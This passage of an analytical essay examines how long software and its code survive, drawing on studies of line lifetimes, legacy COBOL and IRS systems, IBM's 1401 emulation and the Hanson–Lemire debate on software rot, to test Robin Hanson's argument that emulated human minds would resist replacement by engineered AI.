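Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021), in *Software evolution*, followed 290 million lines of code in 89 open-source projects. They counted a line as dead when someone deleted it or changed anything in it except the spacing. About 30 percent of a typical project's lines had survived to the end of the study, so they used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate each project's median line lifetime. This median was 2.4 years for the middle project and between about 1.5 and 4.3 years for half of the projects.

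Renaming one variable can end the recorded lifespan of dozens of lines under this definition, so the researchers repeated the count for individual words and symbols. These lasted a little longer, with a median of 2.9 years. The researchers included only popular projects with at least ten years of history and nearly continuous activity, and they warn that this selection is itself survivorship bias.

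Erik Bernhardsson had found something similar by a simpler method in *The half-life of code & the ship of Theseus* (2016). He took snapshots of open-source projects at different dates, measured how much code from each earlier period remained, and fitted a curve that assumes a constant risk of removal. The half-life over all his projects was about 3.3 years, but ranged from 0.32 years for Angular, a tool for building websites, to 6.6 years for Linux.

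Suppose a program's lines have a half-life of 3.3 years, with a constant risk of removal. Twenty years is about six half-lives, so about 1.5 percent of the original lines would remain. A program that began with a million lines would still have about 15,000 of them, and it would be true to say that it contained twenty-year-old code.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as the same line. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, studied 32.5 million lines in 120 projects written in TypeScript. The median lifetime of a line is 1.3 years if moving or rewriting it counts as ending its life, and 3.0 years if only deleting it does. The longer figure is more relevant to Hanson's argument, because a line that is moved or tidied up usually still serves the same purpose. That figure is probably somewhat too high, though, because Gurov estimates that his method missed about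 a quarter of deletions.

Gurov also found that lines tend to be deleted together. Of 11 million deletions, 45 percent came from removing whole files, and another 19 percent came from changes that deleted more than a hundred lines of a file. The 1.5 percent surviving after twenty years would therefore probably be spread unevenly through the program, and a few old parts might be nearly intact while everything around them was new.

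### Whether age and size make software safer

The short lifetime of typical software doesn't refute Hanson's analogy, because he compares emulated minds to large, old systems. The analogy holds only if those systems are less likely to be replaced than the average system.

Older lines of code seem to be safer. Spinellis and colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution to the lifetimes of lines in each project. In this distribution, the risk at age *t* is proportional to *t* raised to the power α − 1, so the risk falls with age if α is less than 1. α was below 1 in every project, with a median of 0.52. At that value, a ten-year-old line is about a third as likely to disappear in the next month as a one-year-old line.

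Many more lines survive for a long time if the risk of removal falls with age. With the same half-life of 3.3 years but an α of 0.52, about 17 percent of lines would remain after twenty years, compared with 1.5 percent at constant risk. One of Bernhardsson's results fits the falling risk better than his constant-risk curve. In the version-control program Git, about 40 percent of lines remained after ten years, while a constant risk with Git's half-life of about six years would leave only 32 percent.

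But the risk can fall with age even if age doesn't make any system safer, because the fragile systems go first. In the firm that starts nine two-year systems and one forty-year system every year, any system that reaches age three is certain to last another thirty-seven years, because only the forty-year systems are left. Gurov found that the risk of deletion was 12.5 times as high in projects near the top of the range as in projects near the bottom, so mixtures of this kind matter in practice. He also found that half of all lines were gone within three years when he followed the later versions of rewritten lines. An earlier version of his study had counted rewritten lines as survivors without following them further, and it reported that more than half of all lines are never deleted.

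Spinellis and colleagues suggest that some code may also last partly because people are afraid to change it. They found that developers who had been on a project longer tended to remove longer-lived lines. In 81 of the 89 projects, lines that developers wrote and later removed themselves had shorter lives than lines that someone else removed. That fits a reluctance to touch other people's old code, but it could also be because developers leave projects and someone else has to remove their lines later.

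For whole systems, the Norwegian surveys suggest the opposite, that the risk of replacement rose with age. In every survey, the systems being replaced were on average older than all the systems in use, by between 1.3 and 3.9 years. If age made no difference to the risk, the two averages would be the same. There could still be a small group of very old systems that hardly anyone dares to replace. The surveys covered so few systems over ten years old that averages can't show whether the risk falls again at thirty.

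Software rot could explain why lines of code become less likely to be removed as they age, while whole systems become more likely to be replaced. People avoid changing a program's older parts, so the lines there remain until someone discards the whole program. If so, the survival of old lines doesn't show that they are still useful, and Hanson's case still depends on brains rotting more slowly than software.

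There is less evidence about size. Spinellis and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.35 between the size of a project and how long its lines last. The correlation disappeared when they compared only the rank order of projects, which suggests that a few very large projects produced it. Larger projects may also be older. Even if lines do last longer in large systems, the systems themselves may be no less likely to be replaced.

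The scientific software is better evidence for Hanson's view. Infrastructure software lasted about three times as long as code written for a single publication, which Jones attributes to the many people who depend on it and want it to survive. This is the kind of entrenchment Hanson describes, but the infrastructure software still had a half-life of only about six years.

### Lifetimes in economic doublings

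If the world economy doubles every 15 to 20 years, the Norwegian systems that organisations were replacing in 2013 had lasted about half a doubling, and half of a typical project's lines of code are gone in less than a quarter of a doubling. Businesses have used software for about sixty years, or three to four doublings, which is a very short record by Hanson's measure. World growth has also varied too little in that time to show whether software lifetimes are better measured in years or in doublings.

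A program would have to run for at least 150 years to last ten doublings, so any estimate of survival over that period depends on the shape of the survival curve far beyond the data. Constant risk and an average life of ten years imply a half-life of about seven years. Of systems with that half-life, about 3 in 10 million would still be running after 150 years if the risk stayed constant, and about 3 in 100 would be if it fell with age as steeply as it does for lines of code. The Norwegian surveys suggest that even constant risk may overstate the survival of whole business systems, at least in their first decade or so.

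## COBOL systems in banks and governments

Most business systems seem to last less than a decade, but a few have run for about sixty years, and these few are the best evidence for Hanson's analogy. They do jobs a country can't easily stop doing, such as collecting taxes and moving money between bank accounts. Their owners know better designs exist, and some have spent decades trying to replace the old systems.

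Many of these programs are in COBOL, the Common Business Oriented Language, which dates from 1959. Its instructions look a little like English. A programmer might write SUBTRACT WITHDRAWAL FROM BALANCE to take money out of an account. According to Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018), early programmers often went into offices where few people knew what a computer was, learned how the staff did their work with index cards or punch cards, and turned the same steps into code.

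COBOL programs usually run on mainframes, large computers built to process huge numbers of transactions without stopping. Mainframes often work in batches. For example, a bank might collect the day's payments and update every account in one overnight run.

Nobody knows how much COBOL remains in use. Increment repeats an estimate of hundreds of billions of lines without saying who made it. It attributes another common claim, that 95 percent of cash-machine transactions pass through COBOL, to companies whose business is maintaining such systems. Widely quoted totals such as 220 billion or 800 billion lines also warrant caution, because no one can inspect all the private systems they are meant to cover. Organisations' counts of their own code are more reliable. The Bank of New York Mellon said in 2012 that it used 112,500 COBOL programs totalling 343 million lines, and the US Social Security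 Administration reported about 60 million lines in 2014.

Most of the bank's programs are small and do routine things like producing a report. Increment explains that the difficulty is in how they interact. In older COBOL, any part of a program can change any variable, and a GO TO instruction can send the computer to any other part. A programmer who wants to replace one section therefore can't be sure what else relies on it. Hanson has this spaghetti code in mind when he compares a brain to old financial software.

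### The Individual Master File

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in a 1960s system called the Individual Master File. Much of it is written in assembly language, which is closer than COBOL to the machine's own instructions and harder to read.

Every night, the Master File takes in the latest returns and payments, prepares them, and posts each one to the right account. It then analyses the result and produces data for refunds, notices and other systems. Nobody uses it directly, and IRS employees instead look up accounts and enter changes through another old system, the Integrated Data Retrieval System, which more than 60,000 of them use every day. In a privacy assessment approved in May 2026, the IRS (2026) lists 37 connections between the Master File and other systems or agencies, including the fraud detection program, the system that handles tax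 liens, and the Census Bureau.

The IRS has been trying to replace the Master File for about 25 years. It launched the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE) around 2000 as part of a wider modernization program. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that the whole program received $295 million in fiscal year 1998 and $406 million at its peak in 2002. CADE didn't replace the Master File, and the IRS has been trying again since at least 2009, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024). HigherGov's *Customer Account Data Engine 2 (CADE 2)* describes the second project, CADE 2, as the agency's modernized core tax processing system. But CADE 2 reads its data from the Master File's files, so the intended replacement is now one of the 37 connections.

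In 2024, the IRS tested a new processing engine and hoped to switch to it for the 2025 filing season. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024) reported that the commissioner then postponed the switch until after the season "out of an abundance of caution". Nextgov/FCW also reported that 2028 was an optimistic date for retiring the old system, based on internal projections at the time.

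The engine has handled some of the regular runs since mid-2025, according to the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. Programmers have also been translating the pre-posting stage into Java, a more modern language, and putting the new code into service a few runs at a time. They plan to translate more of the assembly code in 2026 and 2027. So the Master File is still in service in 2026, with some new parts.

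Money doesn't currently seem to be the main obstacle to modernization. Bracken (2026), in *Inflation Reduction Act funds dwindling, but IRS still has billions for tech*, reports that the IRS has $8.6 billion left for technology and operations support from a 2022 law. But its IT department lost 31 percent of its staff in 2025, according to MeriTalk, and the agency closed the office that helped oversee modernization. The Treasury says that new employees increasingly don't know the old languages, and that most employees who do know them could retire.

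The savings from replacing an old system may be smaller than people expect. In 2025, the IRS spent about $98 million to run its tax account systems, which include the Master File, and $194 million to develop them. If modern systems cost a quarter to a third as much to run, the IRS would save about $65–74 million a year. At 5 percent interest, those savings would be worth roughly $1.3–1.5 billion today if they continued indefinitely, enough to pay for only about seven years of development at the 2025 rate. The comparison is rough because some of the development money buys new services for taxpayers, but it suggests that lower running costs alone would hardly justify such a long project. The Treasury mainly argues that modernization would reduce the risk of relying on outdated languages and data structures.

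### What auditors have found

The Master File is an extreme case, but other governments and agencies have similar systems. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, identified the ten critical federal systems that most needed modernizing. They were about 8 to 51 years old, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). Together they cost about $337 million a year to run, according to a summary with the same title by the software vendor mLogica.

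GAO repeated the exercise in *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). It asked 24 agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to modernize, scored the 69 systems they named on features such as age, cost and security, and picked the worst 11. These were between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. Four had also been on the 2019 list.

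GAO was looking for the worst systems, so these ages aren't evidence of how long government software usually lasts. They do show that important systems can stay in use for more than three economic doublings.

The 2019 list also provides evidence, which the Norwegian surveys couldn't, on whether very old systems become nearly impossible to replace. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten, so even the systems that most worried the auditors were not all permanent. At that rate, half the list would be done in about eleven years. This is a rough guess from ten systems that Congress was watching, and modernizing a system can mean porting it.

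GAO also found that about 80 percent of federal IT spending goes on operating and maintaining what agencies already have. This figure includes the upkeep of new systems, though people often quote it as the cost of legacy ones, and GAO says nobody knows how much goes to old technology. A high share is also partly normal. The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) found that some large public bodies spend 70–85 percent of their technology budgets on upkeep, compared with 67–70 percent in heavily regulated private industries and about 60 percent among the most digitally advanced organisations.

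The UK review estimates that 28 percent of central government systems were legacy in 2024, up from 26 percent a year earlier. It counts a system as legacy if, for example, the supplier no longer supports it or nobody can update it, so some of these systems may be fairly young. Others are decades old. The Police National Computer, the main database of criminal records, dates from 1974, and every front-line police force still used it in 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023).

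The review also says that an old system often costs three to four times as much to maintain as a modern one, and cites the UK tax authority's COBOL contracts. If that is right, low running costs don't explain why the old systems persist.

### Running 1401 programs on System/360

In the examples so far, owners kept using their software while moving it to newer versions of similar machines. Hanson's scenario is more drastic because brain software would have to move to hardware that works on quite different principles. IBM did something similar for its customers in the 1960s.

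IBM's 1401 was a very popular business computer. In April 1964, IBM announced the System/360 family, which used a different set of instructions, so programs for the 1401 would not run on it. Customers who had to rewrite all their programs might as well buy from another company, and Honeywell was already offering a way to move 1401 programs to its own computer.

In an email published in *Mod 30 Emulation of 1401* (Brooks and Garner, 2012), Fred Brooks, who led the System/360 project, recalls that it nearly failed in January 1964, when the head of another IBM division proposed selling a faster 1401 instead of the smaller System/360 models. The 1401's market made up more than half of the machines that IBM expected to sell. Brooks flew to the laboratory where engineers were developing the Model 30, one of the smaller machines, and three of his colleagues spent the night designing a way to make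 it run 1401 programs. By morning they had code for the most common operations and estimated that the Model 30 would run 1401 programs at least four times as fast as a real 1401. IBM then cancelled the faster 1401.

The Model 30 carried out each instruction by following a sequence of tiny steps held in a read-only memory. These steps opened and closed paths through the processor's circuits to, for example, fetch a number, add it to another and store the result. *1401 Compatibility Feature on the IBM System/360 Model 30*, by McCormack, Schansman and Womack, explains that IBM added a second block of steps that made mostly the same circuits carry out 1401 instructions. The 1401 numbered its memory locations in decimal and the Model 30 used binary, so the engineers added a table to convert between them. They also stored characters in the Model 30's code and translated them back to the 1401's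 code only for the few operations that depended on it.

Customers could then run their old programs without changing them. According to IBM's manual for the feature, the Model 30 ran 1401 instructions several times faster than a 1401 did, but only about half as fast as it ran in its own mode. Brain software in an em economy might be similarly inefficient, since software written for a computer can use the hardware more efficiently than software that models something else.

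The engineers had the 1401's manuals, but these didn't cover everything. In a letter to Brooks, the computer designer Robert Garner mentions undocumented operations and side effects that 1401 programmers had discovered and used. An emulator that followed only the manuals would have broken programs that relied on those effects. In a brain, every effect is undocumented, and researchers would have to find out which ones matter.

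IBM supported 1401 emulation well beyond the first System/360 machines. IBM's *1401/1440/1460 OS Emulator on Models 135/145/155* (1972) shows that the old programs could run on the next generation of computers. Announcement letters quoted in *IBM 360 model 20 (vs. 30) as first 1401 compatible* (Garner, Claunch and colleagues, 2019) show that IBM announced another version in 1979, for $100 a month, and withdrew it on 1 September 1982. IBM therefore supported 1401 programs on other machines for up to about 18 years, roughly the time the economy takes to double. The dates don't show how many customers still ran them by the end.

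This supports Hanson's claim that emulation can keep software in use after its hardware is obsolete, but it also shows how emulation can make that software easier to replace. McCormack and colleagues say that the feature is "never a solution in itself" and recommend it as part of a gradual conversion. A customer could install the new computer at once, write new programs for new jobs, and replace the old programs one by one or let them run until nobody needed them. Firms could do much the same if ems and engineered AI ran on the same computers. Ems would keep their old jobs for a while, but emulation would not stop firms from moving those jobs to other software later.

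### Two ways of replacing an old system

Replacing a large system can take a long time even when its owner is determined. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernize its patient health records system. The Government Accountability Office says the department abandoned the first three attempts because of poor planning, high costs and slow progress.

The fourth attempt began in 2017, when the department decided to buy a commercial system. The first hospital began using it in October 2020, and four more sites followed in 2022. In April 2023, the department paused the rollout because patients and clinicians said the system wasn't meeting expectations. It added one more hospital in March 2024 and then announced that it would resume the rollout. GAO reported in March 2025 that most users at the first five sites were still dissatisfied, although less so than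 before.

The IRS has recently had more success with part of the Master File. It translates the old code in small pieces and puts each piece into service while the rest of the system keeps running. If a new piece fails, the programmers know roughly where to look, and they can compare its results with those of the code it replaced. The agency also plans to use AI tools to translate the COBOL in the retrieval system its employees use, and it wants the new screens to look like the old ones so that they need little retraining.

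Porting a program is plausibly less risky than replacing it with a new product. The IRS can test its translation against the old program, whereas a hospital that buys a different system must also change how thousands of people work. The comparison is limited because medical records and tax accounts are very different, and the IRS hasn't finished.

Private firms have attempted large replacements too. Increment says that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent a reported US$750 million and five years moving its core software off a COBOL mainframe, but Increment could not establish how the project ended. Such a cost may be worth it for a large bank if the new system lets it offer things that the old one couldn't, but the return is much less obvious if the new system only does the same job. Chris Livesey of Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools and so has an interest in the answer, told Increment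 that the best outcome of a rewrite is being "back to square one".

Ports are awkward evidence for Hanson because when the IRS translates a tax rule from assembly into Java, it keeps the rule but replaces the old program. The programmers can also read and reorganize the new version. An emulation would preserve a brain's abilities without making them easier to read or reorganize, so it would be more like running a 1401 program on a Model 30 than like translating the Master File. If someone found a way to move people's skills into a more orderly system, those skills could last a long time while brain software disappeared.

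### Would the same things protect a mind?

Old systems survive partly because nobody has written down all their rules. The people who learned how a bank worked in 1970 put that knowledge into code and then retired, so the code may now be the bank's only record of why it treats certain accounts differently. Brains pose a similar problem. A good accountant can't list everything she knows, and reading it from a scan of her brain would be much harder than reading COBOL.

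Employers regularly replace accountants without extracting what they know. A new accountant asks questions, looks at old invoices, makes a few mistakes and eventually learns most of the job. The firm doesn't need to copy the old accountant's brain because the new accountant can learn the same things. Undocumented knowledge would therefore protect emulated minds as a category from replacement only if engineered AI couldn't learn a job in a similar way.

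Switching over is usually less dangerous in ordinary jobs than in a system like the IRS's, which processes the accounts of about 163 million taxpayers. If a new system handled 99 percent of them correctly, it would still get about 1.6 million wrong and delay people's refunds. It therefore has to match the old system almost exactly from the first day of the filing season. An accountant's replacement only has to be about as good as the accountant, who also makes mistakes. Firms already have ways to catch those mistakes, and they can try a new worker in one office before hiring more. Some jobs are exceptions, such as air traffic control, where an employer can't let a replacement learn from mistakes.

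The Master File's connections to 37 other systems protect it from replacement because all of them would have to keep working after a change. Minds are connected to other people and institutions through speech, documents and law, and one person's job may involve far more than 37 connections. However, the other systems generally need the Master File's output in the right format and don't depend on which program produces it. Like the roads that outlasted horses, a mind's connections don't protect the old kind of mind from a replacement that can use them.

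Budget pressures can lead governments to keep an old system even when replacing it would save money. In the UK review, half of respondents said that money for fixing legacy systems often goes to something else. The agency that licenses drivers, for example, had to put off modernization to pay for changes in electric vehicle policy. New policies usually get priority because they have a deadline and a minister's support, while the old system will probably run for another year. Managers who employ ems could put off change for similar reasons. But Hanson assumes a very competitive economy, in which a firm that kept putting off a switch to cheaper software would lose business to firms that had switched.

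Emulated minds might be better protected than old programs in one respect. COBOL systems need people who can change them whenever the law changes, and those people are retiring. According to Increment, the US Office of Personnel Management expected in 2014 that its costs would rise by 10 to 15 percent a year for this reason, enough to double them in five to seven years. An em accountant could read a new tax law herself. She would need engineers to maintain the emulator, but they wouldn't need to understand accounting or how her brain does it.

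The biggest difference between ems and COBOL systems is that a firm can save money by replacing only part of what its ems do. Suppose a mainframe costs 100 a year to run and does ten jobs for a bank. If the bank moves nine of them to a new system, it may save only 20, because the last job still needs the mainframe and someone who knows COBOL. The bank must also pay for the new system, so it could be worse off until it moves the tenth. Suppose instead that the bank employs a thousand em accountants who divide their time equally among ten tasks. If engineered AI takes over nine of the tasks, the bank needs only a hundred ems. It saves something with each task it automates, even if nobody ever works out how to automate the tenth.

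This would be less true of jobs whose tasks are hard to separate. An em who checks a supplier's invoices might notice small changes that suggest the supplier is about to go bankrupt, and warn the colleague who places the orders. If the bank gave the invoices to a program that checked only the sums, it would lose that warning. Hanson expects brain software to do best in tangled jobs like this, and a firm might well keep ems in them for the same reason that banks keep COBOL. Ems would be protected only until engineered AI could do enough of the tangled tasks together.

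## Linux, Apache and the dispute over software rot

The old tax and banking systems have become very hard to change, and Hanson thinks the same happens to most successful software. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he hypothesizes more generally that systems that adapt to one context tend to become "more fragile and harder to readapt to new contexts". He says he sees this in brains, product designs, species and single cells as well as in programs.

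### The exchange with Lemire

In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), Lemire attacked a stronger version of Hanson's idea. He called it "Hanson's law of computing", under which every software system is bound to decline. He distinguished the decline Hanson described, which results from updates, from ordinary bit rot, in which a program stops working because nobody updates it while the software around it changes.

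Lemire's main counterexample is the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Linus Torvalds wrote it in the early 1990s for one kind of PC, and programmers have changed it heavily ever since. It now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Apache, a widely used web server, has had so many repairs that its name is a pun on "a patched server". Lemire says that updates have made the Oracle database more flexible, as well as the Java library he uses, which dates from 1998 or earlier. He argues that if old software became inflexible, every start-up would have to write its own database and web server, but they download old ones instead.

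He thinks programmers manage this mainly through modularity. Linux had over 20 million lines of code when he wrote, far more than anyone can remember. But if a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines. When people do throw software away, he often blames the programmers, who enjoy writing code more than reading it. He also blames technical debt, which builds up when people make changes in a hurry without proper tests or design.

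Lemire also argued that if Hanson is right, "software age" should be measurable. A program that people change constantly should then age faster than one they leave alone, but Lemire expects it to age more slowly.

Hanson replied almost a year later that Lemire's examples had grown old and large because they kept the same core architecture, which happened to suit a stable problem. He argued that when a problem changes enough to need a different architecture, people mostly have to start again. As an example, he cited Lemire's concession that some companies were leaving Oracle because it wasn't designed to run on thousands of servers. He also thought people start again far too often for young programmers' tastes to explain it. The Norwegian surveys give him some support, since managers said they replaced systems mainly because the old ones were hard to integrate and maintain.

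Lemire had complained that Hanson offered no mechanism. Hanson later described one in *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, in conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard. To accommodate something new, programmers usually have to make matching changes in several parts of a program. Suppose the furniture shop starts letting customers pay in instalments. The programmer changes the sales screen, the invoices and the monthly report so that all three count a half-paid sofa the same way. After that, anyone who changes how one of them counts it must also change the other two. After a few hundred such changes, even a small request takes weeks.

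Callard asked why programmers don't make changes that avoid these matches. Hanson said he had no good answer, but that anyone who writes a lot of software sees it happen. He can therefore describe how rot builds up but can't show that it is inevitable.

### Lehman's laws

The best-known research on this question began in 1968, when IBM asked an engineer named Meir Lehman to investigate how its programmers worked. According to Godfrey and German's *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (2013), he found that they were writing more lines of code per day but suspected that their productivity over the whole life of the product had fallen. He and his colleague Laszlo Belady went on to study how large programs change, and Lehman eventually formulated eight laws.

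The laws apply to programs that are part of the world they serve, such as a payroll system, which has to change when tax law does. Lehman contrasted these with programs that people can derive from an exact specification, such as one that multiplies two matrices. Three of the laws are relevant to rot:

- **Continuing change:** a program becomes less satisfactory over time unless people keep adapting it.
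- **Increasing complexity:** as people change a program, it becomes more complex and harder to develop further, unless they work to reduce the complexity.
- **Declining quality:** a program's quality appears to decline unless people carefully maintain it and adapt it to changes in its surroundings.

Hanson and Lemire could both accept the law of increasing complexity, since it supports Hanson's claim that complexity grows but makes an exception, as Lemire can point out, when people work to contain it. They disagree about how much that work costs and whether it keeps succeeding. Foote and Yoder (1997), in *Big Ball of Mud*, an essay on why so much software is badly organised, are closer to Lemire. They think a sustained commitment to reorganising code can stop its decline and even reverse it, although some systems get so bad that people have to tear them down. Hanson told Callard that programmers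 can reorganise a program repeatedly, but that it works less well each time. If he is right, every program that keeps changing eventually becomes too expensive to save. But he gives no measurements, and Foote and Yoder also argue from experience.

The law is also hard to test. If a program's complexity falls, a defender can always say that someone must have worked to reduce it. According to Godfrey and German, critics have said the evidence for the laws is weak, and Lehman and his co-authors replied that they used "law" as social scientists do and did not expect exact, unvarying relationships.

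### How Linux has grown

Linux is a good source of evidence because all of its past versions are public. In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson examined 810 versions released between March 1994 and August 2008 and found support for the laws about growth. They also describe an earlier study, which found that the kernel grew faster and faster over its first six years.

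This growth is weaker evidence against Hanson than it seems, because thousands of people joined the project in those years. Growth should slow if each change makes the next one harder, but new programmers can offset that. If a program's growth doubles while the number of programmers triples, each programmer is adding a third less on average than before.

Israeli and Feitelson also measured complexity by counting the branches in each function, a small named piece of a program. A function with many branches is harder to understand because it can run in many ways. The average fell over time, mainly because programmers added many small functions, so the fall supports Lemire less than it seems to. Suppose a program has ten functions with ten branches each, and programmers add thirty more with two branches each. The average falls from ten to four, although the original ten functions are as complicated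 as before.

Much of the growth was also in code that is easy to add, such as drivers. A driver lets a computer use a particular device, such as a printer. Israeli and Feitelson describe the drivers, and the code for particular processors, as practically external to the core of the kernel. Godfrey and German say that drivers had grown to more than 60 percent of the source code, that they are mostly independent of each other, and that their communication with the rest of the kernel is fairly limited. In Hanson's terms, most drivers are content. Adding ten thousand of them is more like adding sofas to the shop's program than changing how it stores prices. This supports his claim that Linux could grow so large because its architecture stayed much the same.

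However, drivers haven't always been so separate. Godfrey and German explain that kernel developers gradually simplified the connections between drivers and the rest of the system, and made it possible to load a driver while the kernel is running. Driver writers now need to know much less about the kernel. The developers had therefore made an old and very large program easier to extend. Lemire says this happens, and it's hard to explain if software always rots. It's less clear that the developers could have replaced the core of the kernel in the same way.

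The amount of code and the number of branches don't measure how long a useful change takes. To measure software age as Lemire wanted, researchers could time similar programmers making similar changes to young and old versions of many programs. They would need to include abandoned programs. Lemire says the best projects get the most updates, but this weakens his own argument, because Linux's initial flexibility may be the reason it gets so many updates.

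### Whether Hanson's answer could be wrong

Hanson's reply risks explaining every case after the fact. He can say that a program lasted because its architecture suited a stable problem, or that people replaced it because its architecture didn't suit the problem well enough. He also defines architecture as hard to change, so he could classify whatever Linux developers manage to change as content.

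He could avoid this by saying in advance which problems are stable. He comes close when he tells Callard that software libraries for matrices have not rotted. Mathematicians aren't tempted to redefine a matrix, so programmers can leave the code alone for decades and it still basically works. With Lehman's distinction, other people could make the same prediction without first looking at which programs survived, because a program with an exact and permanent specification should last.

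Linux passes this test less easily. Israeli and Feitelson classify operating systems among the programs that have to keep changing, and the Linux kernel, first written for one type of PC, now runs on phones and in data centres. Hanson could fairly say that the underlying problem of sharing a processor and memory among programs stayed the same throughout. But if a problem counts as stable through changes that large, it is hard to say which problems would be unstable.

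A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that Hanson's reply also confuses an architecture that loses flexibility as people build on it with one that was never flexible enough for what people later want. Only the first is rot, and Oracle's trouble with thousands of servers looks like a limit that was there from the beginning. Lemire said much the same when he denied that companies were leaving Oracle because it had got worse.

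Software can lose work because it has rotted or because new work exceeds limits it always had, and the difference matters for brains. Even if Hanson is right that evolved brain machinery has hardly rotted, it could still have limits that nobody noticed while all the jobs were ones that people could do. If work in an em economy came to depend on, say, keeping a million facts in mind at once, brain software would lose that work without having rotted.

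### Why rot both protects and destroys

As a legacy system rots, it becomes tangled and harder to replace. But it also becomes worse at adapting, which gives its owner more reason to replace it.

The earlier example of a rewrite shows how the two effects combine. The rewrite costs 300, money earns 5 percent interest, and the project has a 50 percent chance of failing. Waiting a year saves the firm 15 in interest, so with even odds of failure, the rewrite is worthwhile once a successful one would save at least 30 a year. Suppose the old system starts out as good as a new one would be, and rot then adds 2 to its yearly cost every year. Ignoring any rot in the new system, the firm should rewrite after fifteen years. If the tangle also doubles the cost of the rewrite, the firm should wait thirty years. The higher rewrite cost therefore delays the replacement by fifteen years but doesn't prevent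 it.

Hanson seems to expect roughly this. According to Scalable Path's summary of the August 2025 interview, he argues that very few systems go 40 to 50 years without being completely replaced. The summary also distinguishes rot, which builds up even when programmers write clean code, from technical debt, which they can remove by going back and doing the work properly.

Very few systems probably last forty years, but this is weak evidence of rot, because few would last that long even if age didn't affect the risk of replacement. The Norwegian surveys are better evidence, since they suggest that the risk rises with age. Linux is about 35 years old, so it isn't yet a counterexample to Hanson's claim. The Individual Master File is over 50, but one exception is consistent with his "very few".

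The economy doubles about three times in forty to fifty years, and an em economy would double that many times in about three months. Hanson's argument requires emulated brains to remain in use through many more doublings than that.

A system would be safest from replacement if it were hard to rebuild and easy to adapt. A comment on Overcoming Bias argues that the more adaptable an entrenched system is, the less reason anyone has to switch. Hanson's hope that emulated brains will last depends on brains having both properties.

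### Ageing minds and young copies

Hanson's solution to rot in emulated brains is to replace rigid old ems with young copies, since he sees little rot in the mental machinery that people use to learn. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he guesses that an em would work for a century or two before it could no longer compete with younger minds, and would then retire to a life of leisure, run at a slower speed.

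He assumes that people become less flexible mainly because of learning. He told Callard that old software becomes inflexible even when its hardware doesn't decay, and he thinks brains probably do too. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, and learning is not thought to be the cause. Lemire likewise points to physical damage, and adds that older people have less reason to learn new skills when they can already make a living from their existing ones.

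The disagreement matters less for ems than for humans. An em's simulated cells would die only if engineers made them. If cell damage causes most of the decline, ems would stay flexible for longer than Hanson expects. If learning causes most of the decline, young copies would solve the problem.

Young copies could also be very cheap to train. Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a person, so twenty years of education would take about a week. A firm could train one em and then copy it as many times as it liked. The furniture shop could restore its program from 1994 too, but someone would have to rewrite every rule added since, whereas a young em could learn those rules by reading the manual and asking questions.

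On the mailing list in 2016, Rafal Smigrodzki suggested that engineers could instead keep an old em's important memories and clear out the clutter. Hanson replied that people try to rejuvenate old software this way, and that it is "very hard and has only limited success". Starting again with a young copy is more plausible because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the mind works.

The supply of young people would be a problem, though. A child takes about eighteen years to grow up, which is more than 200 doublings of an em economy, while an em would finish a two-century career in about ten weeks. So firms would have to keep reusing existing scans, and each new copy would have to catch up on a history that grew by a thousand subjective years every year.

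People are good at this kind of catching up. Children learn to read and to program computers with brains that evolved before either activity existed, which suggests that brains are general-purpose. But people designed those activities for other people to learn, and brains might find jobs designed to suit engineered AI much harder. By the law of continuing change, unaltered software becomes less satisfactory as the world around it changes, and this applies to a perfectly preserved brain design. Engineers can also train a new AI from scratch when an old one becomes hard to adapt, so the advantage of starting young isn't unique to brains.

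### What would have to last

Linux has lasted partly because programmers keep replacing its code. Assuming Bernhardsson's half-life of 6.6 years and a constant risk of removal, only 2 or 3 percent of the original code would remain after 35 years. Most people would still call it the same system, because it kept working while programmers replaced it piece by piece.

Readers of Overcoming Bias had a similar argument about cities. One wrote that cities don't rot as empires do, because their streets, markets and rubbish collection keep working while people replace the parts. Another answered that if the residents, the government and the buildings are all different, all that has lasted is people's habit of settling there.

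Suppose a firm replaces an em accountant's mental arithmetic with a calculator, then her memory of old invoices with a database, and finally her judgement of customers with a trained model. The accounts get done every day and the firm may still use her name, but by the end no brain software is left, so the job's survival isn't enough to support Hanson's claim.

A new piece of Linux is different because its programmer has to make it fit the rest of the kernel. Brain software might last in a similar sense if later designers had to fit their work to an organisation that came from brains. Hanson expects some of this as ems learn to take brains apart. In the 2016 chapter, he adds that builders of other kinds of robot would then use similar parts because they would fit easily into an em economy.

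A reader of *Can Human-Like Software Win?* on Overcoming Bias thought this process would get rid of the people. He argued that most jobs need only part of a human mind and computing power is scarce, so firms would remove whatever a job didn't use. An em on a help line would not need to feel insulted, and an em programmer would not need sexual desires or a wish for glory. An em that only sorted satellite pictures might not need speech. After a few such changes, he thought, ordinary people would stop seeing the result as human.

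Another reader replied that speech and general thinking are very useful inside firms, so there would be little reason to remove them. He added that when single cells evolved into larger organisms, they kept many of their old systems and put them to new uses. This is a good argument that speech would persist, but a much weaker one that taking offence would, since a help-line company would probably pay for an agent who never minded being sworn at.

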